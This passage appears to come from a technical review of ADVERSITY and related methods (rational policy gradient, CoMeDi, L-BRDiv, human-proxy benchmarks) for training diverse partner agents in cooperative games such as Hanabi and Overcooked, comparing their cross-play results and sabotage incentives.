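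The adversaries to Rank Bot, for example, score about 2 with Rank Bot, 10 with Clone Bot and 20 with Color Bot and OBL, though they never trained with Clone Bot, Color Bot or OBL. An agent that deliberately lost with every unfamiliar partner could not get these scores.

SPWR agents score near zero with almost every partner. The main cross-play matrix has two exceptions, the agents trained against Color Bot and Clone Bot, which score about 10 with Rank Bot. But in the appendix, which lists three seeds for each repulser, no SPWR agent scores above 1.5 with Rank Bot. The two sets of results may come from different training runs.

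The other rows for ADVERSITY are less clear. The adversaries to Color Bot are clearly incompatible with it, but they score between 3 and 9 with Rank Bot, so they did not simply rediscover Rank Bot's conventions.

The repulser has little visible effect when it is Clone Bot. The adversaries trained against Clone Bot average 7.48 when paired with it. Rank Bot, which never trained against Clone Bot, scores 9.25 with it, while the adversaries to Color Bot average 5.64 with it. The adversaries to Clone Bot also score lower with Color Bot, averaging 5.91, than they do with Clone Bot. They certainly differ from Clone Bot, but no more than some agents that were trained to differ from something else.

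### Where the seeds disagree

OBL and its adversaries averaged 9.07 together across three seeds, which scored 1.67, 20.00 and 5.53. The standard deviation is about 8, so the average describes no seed well.

The second seed stayed largely compatible with OBL, the agent it was supposed to differ from. It scored 20.00 with OBL, hardly less than the adversaries to Rank Bot did, and they had no reason to avoid OBL. It also scored between 11 and 15 with the other three repulsers. It is therefore a fairly good teammate for strangers but failed as an adversary to OBL.

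The first seed has the opposite problem. It scored 24.20 with itself but no more than 5.33 with any agent outside its own group of three. Its cross-play scores resemble those of an SPWR agent, although the sabotage count for the three seeds together averages only 0.09 per game. A signal that Cui and colleagues describe for the adversaries to OBL may explain the low scores. OBL tends to respond to a discard by discarding, whereas its adversaries discard their last card to tell the partner to play. Nothing in the rules links that discard to the partner's hand, so an outsider cannot work out what it means.

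This case shows a weakness in using graceful degradation to test whether an agent is reasonable, because an agent with a sensible but unusual system would also score badly with every available partner. Agreement between seeds can help distinguish such a system from an arbitrary code, and here the level of agreement suggests an arbitrary code. The first seed scored 2.17 with the second and 8.86 with the third, while the second and third scored 13.96 together.

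Cui and colleagues include only the first seed of each group in their main matrix. For OBL and Clone Bot, this is the seed least compatible with the repulser. For Rank Bot it is the most compatible, so there is no sign that they picked the seeds to flatter the method. Still, a reader who saw only that matrix would think that ADVERSITY had reliably moved away from OBL.

The adversaries to Color Bot show a different pattern. The first and third score 21.15 together, but the second scores 8.67 with the first and 2.97 with the third. All three are incompatible with Color Bot, so the method produced diversity here, but not the same kind each time.

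Cui and colleagues conclude that ADVERSITY agents are reproducible across independent runs. Their results support this for Rank Bot and, slightly less well, for Clone Bot. They note the low scores for Color Bot and OBL as exceptions, but those two make up half of the repulsers they tested. For OBL, even the advantage over SPWR is uncertain, because each average comes from only three pairs. The SPWR pairs scored 0, 0 and 10.16, and the ADVERSITY pairs scored 2.17, 8.86 and 13.96.

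### What the design leaves untested

None of the repulsers is an ordinary self-play agent. This choice makes sense because an agent with a private code already fails with nearly every partner, so finding an incompatible one would prove little. But the choice means the experiment does not directly measure how well self-play agents play with ADVERSITY partners. The evidence that self-play conventions are brittle comes from other studies.

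ADVERSITY also differs from SPWR in several ways at once, since it draws partners turn by turn, uses belief models and trains a hierarchy of levels. Its last three levels also set λ to 0, whereas SPWR agents are rewarded for losing to the repulser until the end of training. The final ADVERSITY agents may therefore avoid sabotage because of the turn-by-turn draw, or because the last levels removed any habit of it. Cui and colleagues did not run the ablations (tests with one component removed) that would distinguish these explanations. Two simple checks would have been to count sabotages at level 1, where λ is still 0.25, and to train SPWR with a λ that falls to 0.

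The sabotage count covers only one way to spoil a game. A player can also discard a card it knows to be a 5, which makes it impossible to finish that colour, or withhold hints that its partner needs. Neither action loses a life, so both measures would miss it. Misleading hints are harder to classify. If the repulser plays a bad card after such a hint, the lost life counts as the repulser's, but ADVERSITY rewards hints that the repulser misreads. The even split of lost lives cannot show whether the adversary gave a hint because its copy would find it useful or mainly because the repulser would not.

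Cui and colleagues intended the new agents to serve as test partners, but they neither tested an adaptive agent against them nor trained one with them. Charakorn and colleagues did train generalist agents with partners produced by their own method, in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, and found that agents trained with the more varied partners became more robust. No people played with the ADVERSITY agents either. Clone Bot, which imitates recorded human moves, stands in for human players, but it cannot show whether a person would find an adversary's hints reasonable or learn to follow them during a game. Cui and colleagues released the agents so that other researchers could use them in such tests.

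## Later counterexamples and tests with other games and partners

Hiding the partner's identity removes the incentive for sabotage that hurts every partner equally, but Lauffer and colleagues argue that it leaves an incentive for other kinds of sabotage. They show this with single-move games, in which an agent has no history from which to identify its partner.

### A worse move that still pays

In one of these games, players X and Y choose an action at the same moment and receive the same payoff:

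| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The game has two good conventions, A with C and B with E. Each earns 1, and a team that mixes them earns 0. Action D is worse than C whatever X does.

Suppose the repulser's convention is B with E, and the adversary plays A when it is player X. At λ = 0.25, the value ADVERSITY uses on its first level, the adversary's options as player Y are worth

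C: 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

D: 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 × (−1) = 0.925.

Choosing D lowers the adversary's score with its copy by a tenth of a point and the repulser's score by a whole point. The adversary needs no handshake because it plays D with everyone. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that both ADVERSITY and CoMeDi, the method Sarkar and colleagues developed to prevent handshakes, fail in such games.

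That conclusion is too strong for ADVERSITY as Cui and colleagues ran it. D scores higher than C only while λ is above 1/11, or about 0.091. On the third level λ is 0.09, and C scores slightly higher, at 0.910 against 0.909. On the last three levels λ is 0, so an agent has no reason to choose an action that is worse with every partner. The objection still applies to the first two levels, and to any method that keeps a fixed penalty to the end, such as SPWR.

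Lowering λ has a drawback in this game. Once the penalty is gone, nothing steers the agent away from the repulser's convention, because the game has no earlier moves through which a belief model could pass on a different one. Hanabi has such moves, but the belief model could pass on bad habits along with the conventions. If a slightly wasteful move on level 1 tends to accompany a playable card, the level 2 belief model will treat the move as a signal of that card, which makes it useful to a copy of the agent. Cui and colleagues' sabotage counts would miss most moves of this kind.

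The example is also not turn-based, unlike the games ADVERSITY was designed for. If X could see D before choosing, it could answer with A and lose only a tenth of a point. A Hanabi equivalent would need a repulser that misreads what it sees. For example, a hint might help the copy a little less than another hint would, but the repulser might take it as an instruction to play a useless card.

### Requiring every agent to be a best response

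The remedy that Lauffer and colleagues propose is a constraint. An agent may pursue any goal *O*, including a low score with some other agent, as long as its policy is the best possible reply to at least one partner:

maximise *O*(π₁, …, πₘ) subject to πᵢ ∈ BR(π′) for some partner π′,

where BR(π′) is the set of policies that score highest with π′. In the game above, D is not the best reply to anything, so only the two good conventions remain.

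Nobody can search through every possible partner, so their algorithm, rational policy gradient, gives each agent a special training partner called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator learns to play in whatever way will make the agent, after its next learning step, score badly with the other agents. With θ for an agent's network weights, θᴹ for its manipulator's and *U* for their joint score, the two steps are

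θ′ = θ + ∇*U*(θ, θᴹ)

θᴹ ← θᴹ + ∇*O*(θ′₁, …, θ′ₘ),

where the second gradient is taken with respect to θᴹ and so passes through the agent's own learning step. The manipulators are needed only during training.

The constraint still allows arbitrary conventions, because a private code is the best reply to a partner that uses the same code. As written, it even allows an agent to sabotage the game after a failed handshake. If the partner always completes the handshake, what the agent would do after a failure has no effect on its score. The training procedure never rewards such sabotage, which is a better safeguard than the constraint's definition. Still, Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that training ends in policies that satisfy the constraint. Training also took about three times as long as with plain adversarial diversity, which itself took about twice as long as training without it.

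### Tests in Overcooked and a coin game

The same researchers compared three methods in "cramped room", a small Overcooked kitchen. Plain adversarial diversity here means rewarding high self-play scores and low cross-play scores without protecting against sabotage.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

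Agents trained with the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner could not finish a dish, which only made their strategies look incompatible. Lauffer and colleagues describe no belief resampling in any of these methods, so the scores do not test ADVERSITY.

A second experiment in the same kitchen gives direct evidence that self-play agents can be brittle. Lauffer and colleagues took a fixed self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself and trained an attacker, under the best-response constraint, to lower its score. The pair scored 4.6. The self-play agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the attacker went counterclockwise. Moving counterclockwise is a sensible way to use the kitchen, but the two cooks kept blocking each other.

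This result makes the last row of the table harder to interpret. Lauffer and colleagues read the cross-play score of 240 as a sign that the kitchen allows very little real diversity, yet clockwise and counterclockwise movement are both reasonable, and partners who move in opposite directions can do disastrously. The agents may instead have learned to cope with both directions, because a small part of their training, with a weight of 0.1, paired them with each other. This was meant to prevent low scores caused merely by an unfamiliar partner.

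In another kitchen, "forced coordination", one cook must pass ingredients to the other. Self-play agents trained with a high entropy coefficient tended to agree with each other, as did those trained with a low one, but the two groups were completely incompatible. Raising the entropy coefficient can therefore make agents trained from different seeds agree, as it did for Forkel and colleagues in Hanabi, without making them compatible with agents from a slightly different training setup.

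The coin game STORM shows more clearly how a reasonable agent fails. Two players collect red and green coins on a grid and score when they meet and the game draws the same colour from both collections. Agents trained with rational policy gradient learned to prefer different colours. In a mixed team, each began with its own colour, then picked up a matching coin and earned a partial reward. CoMeDi agents earned nothing in mixed teams. When the researchers added a corner square that took 0.1 points from both players for every step someone stood on it, the CoMeDi agent learned to go there on purpose.

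However, training with different partners was not enough to make an agent robust. In a version of STORM where players can't see each other, an agent trained for diversity with rational policy gradient scored 0.98 by the end of training. Its score fell to 0.25 against an attacker that looked for strategies that other agents could handle but this one could not. An ordinary self-play agent's score fell from 0.98 to 0.16, while an agent that had practised against such attackers scored 0.84.

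### Visible games and partners for people

CoMeDi did much better in the tests by Sarkar and colleagues. It trains a series of agents, each of which must score well with itself and badly with the most compatible of its predecessors. It uses mixed-play to discourage handshakes. Until a random point in the game, each player's moves come from either the new agent or the old one. The new agent then plays with a copy of itself, and only this second part counts, with normal rewards. After a failed handshake, an agent may therefore still be about to play with its copy, in which case sabotage would lower its score.

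In Balance Beam, a plain adversary stepped off the line in 16 per cent of mixed games. A moderate amount of mixed-play ended this behaviour and raised the self-play score to the maximum of 2. With twice as much, the new agent played exactly like its predecessor in 24 per cent of games, so the protection against sabotage had begun to counteract the training for diversity.

Sarkar and colleagues then tested whether such partners help an agent work with people, which the ADVERSITY experiment did not attempt. They trained one agent with eight CoMeDi partners and another with eight partners produced without mixed-play. In a ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, 25 people averaged 3.68 with the first agent, 2.48 with the second and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The first two agents differ only in the use of mixed-play, so this is good evidence that removing sabotage from the training partners made the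 final agent more useful. But in simulations of another kitchen with a partner based on human data, the CoMeDi-trained agent scored 2.94 and the self-play agent 4.52.

Sarkar and colleagues could not apply ADVERSITY's solution directly to Overcooked, because playing with an unfamiliar partner there can lead to observations that are impossible in self-play, such as an untouched plate after a failed handshake. In Hanabi, a different set of hidden cards can often explain a surprising move, but Overcooked's kitchen is fully visible, so there is no hidden information to resample.

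This objection concerns only half of ADVERSITY. Even in a visible game, a program could draw the sign of the reward at random on every turn, and the agent could not predict it from the plate. But the repulser would have to respond to situations it might never have encountered, which Cui and colleagues redrew the cards to avoid. Sarkar and colleagues recommend ADVERSITY for games in which players must infer hidden information, and CoMeDi for those in which they must divide work. Mixed-play also has a weakness, because agents can repeat the handshake on every turn if signalling carries no penalty.

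### Why the most different partners may not be the best training set

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, question whether incompatibility is the right goal. They start from the requirement that an adaptable agent be able to give the best response to any partner it might meet. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is a minimum coverage set if removing any member would leave some partner without one. A good training pool should require the agent to learn every member of this set.

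Pushing partners to be incompatible can miss some of these members. In one of their games, two players walk to the corners of a grid and score according to where they end up:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

An agent needs to learn all four corners, because the best reply to a partner heading for C is to head there too, which scores 8 points. A simple diversity objective for a pool of four partners adds up their self-play scores and subtracts α times the scores of the six mixed pairs. A pool with one partner for each corner scores 36 − 24α, while a pool with two partners for A and two for B scores 40 − 20α, which is higher for every α ≥ 0. The objective therefore favors leaving out C and D, which are too compatible with A and B, and an agent trained with only A and B partners has no reason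 to learn the other two corners.

Rahman and colleagues propose an alternative, L-BRDiv, which replaces the penalty with a condition. Each partner must score better with its intended teammate than with any other teammate in the pool, by at least a small margin. Corner C meets this condition because 8 is more than 6. L-BRDiv was the only method they tested that found all four corners. It also produced agents that did better with unfamiliar partners in three of four games. In the fourth, all mixed pairs scored 0, and the older methods found every corner too.

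Rahman and colleagues deliberately left ADVERSITY out of the comparison. They argue that real teammates might sabotage, so a general method should not exclude partners that do. Cui and colleagues, however, see no value in learning to adapt to such partners. The corner game is a problem mainly for Cui and colleagues' suggestion of building a large pool by training each new adversary to be incompatible with earlier ones. A single adversary used as a test partner doesn't have to cover every convention, but a pool chosen only for incompatibility could leave out moderately different partners that an agent will also meet.

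### Tests with imitations of human players

Researchers can also choose test partners that resemble those the agent will have to work with. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They trained networks to imitate the play in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, whose players follow a shared but flexible set of strategies called the H-Group conventions. They then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated style.

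After the second step, the proxies lost all three lives in at most 0.1 per cent of two-player games with copies of themselves, compared with 11 to 18 per cent for pure imitators. The pure imitators' high failure rate may help explain why some mixed teams that include Clone Bot, also a pure imitator, score poorly. OBL averages 15.90 with Clone Bot but about 21 with the newer proxies.

Researchers can enter an agent for 1,000 games through an online service, which keeps the proxies themselves private. These are the two-player results that Dizdarević and colleagues published:

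| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation, then restrained self-play | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 |

The methods that use human data learned from only 1,858 two-player games. OBL used no human data and came first, scoring 1.72 points below the 22.76 that the proxies average with each other. This is good evidence that its style of play suits at least one human community. Other-Play's high median and much lower mean suggest that it usually cooperates well but loses a substantial share of games completely.

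Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a pool of self-play partners, in this case agents from 36 seeds, each saved at four stages of training. The agent trained with these 144 partners scored only 14.01, so a large pool is not necessarily a useful one. But the result comes from a single training run, and nobody selected the partners for different conventions. It also doesn't show whether a pool of ADVERSITY agents would do better.

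DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, received no Hanabi training and played only 100 games in each setting. A description of the H-Group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, though it still scored 0 in at least half its games. In three-player games it averaged 14.62 with the description and 14.38 without, more than any other entrant, but OBL did not take part in those games. These scores do not show what newer language models can do.

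The proxies also have limits. They predict the human move 63 per cent of the time in two-player games, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave direct tests with people to future work. The training games all come from players who use the H-Group conventions, so the challenge measures compatibility with that style. An agent could do well in the challenge and still fail with reasonable players who use other conventions. ADVERSITY partners could reveal that kind of failure.

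### A self-play agent that reads the game as text

Changing how an agent receives information can also make self-play less brittle. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual string of bits with a written description of the game and gave the possible actions as short phrases. A small language model turns the description and each action into vectors, which the agent combines to estimate the action's value. The agent otherwise learns through ordinary self-play.

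In two-player games, agents from different seeds scored about as well with each other as with themselves. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute this to the way text represents symmetry. Swapping two colours changes only a few words, so the agent can easily apply what it learns about red to blue. An agent that read the same descriptions but chose from a fixed list of numbered actions did worse across seeds, so text input alone was not enough. Like the entropy results, this shows that self-play does not always produce private codes.

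The text-based agent also cooperated better with OBL than the other self-play agents did. Sudhakar and colleagues call it more flexible than OBL because it scores higher with a conventional self-play agent. That inference is weak, since two agents that happen to share conventions can score well together without either adapting to the other. Testing the text-based agent with a partner trained to avoid its conventions would help distinguish flexibility from shared conventions.

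Results are generally less encouraging when agents play with partners trained by a different algorithm. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) finds that leading methods for cooperating without practice perform poorly with such partners in Hanabi.

### Later use of ADVERSITY

Cui and colleagues released their agents for this kind of test, but later studies have mostly discussed ADVERSITY as an idea. Dizdarević and colleagues cite it but do not use it as a baseline. Neither they nor Lauffer and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues report a new run of the full method, so these studies do not confirm or correct the original scores.

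ADVERSITY is also missing from *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork. The library does include CoMeDi, L-BRDiv and Fictitious Co-Play, and it supports full Hanabi. Its ready-made test partners are handwritten players and agents trained by self-play, CoMeDi and two related methods. For human-like Hanabi partners, it refers users to the proxies from the 2025 challenge.

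No algorithm was consistently best in a benchmark that used the library and controlled the compute each one had. Explicitly modelling the partner helped mainly in games where teammates take on distinct roles. The library also makes such comparisons faster. On a small foraging game, one method for generating partners took under two minutes instead of 44. ADVERSITY would need much more compute, but a similar speedup would make it easier to train a large pool of adversaries.
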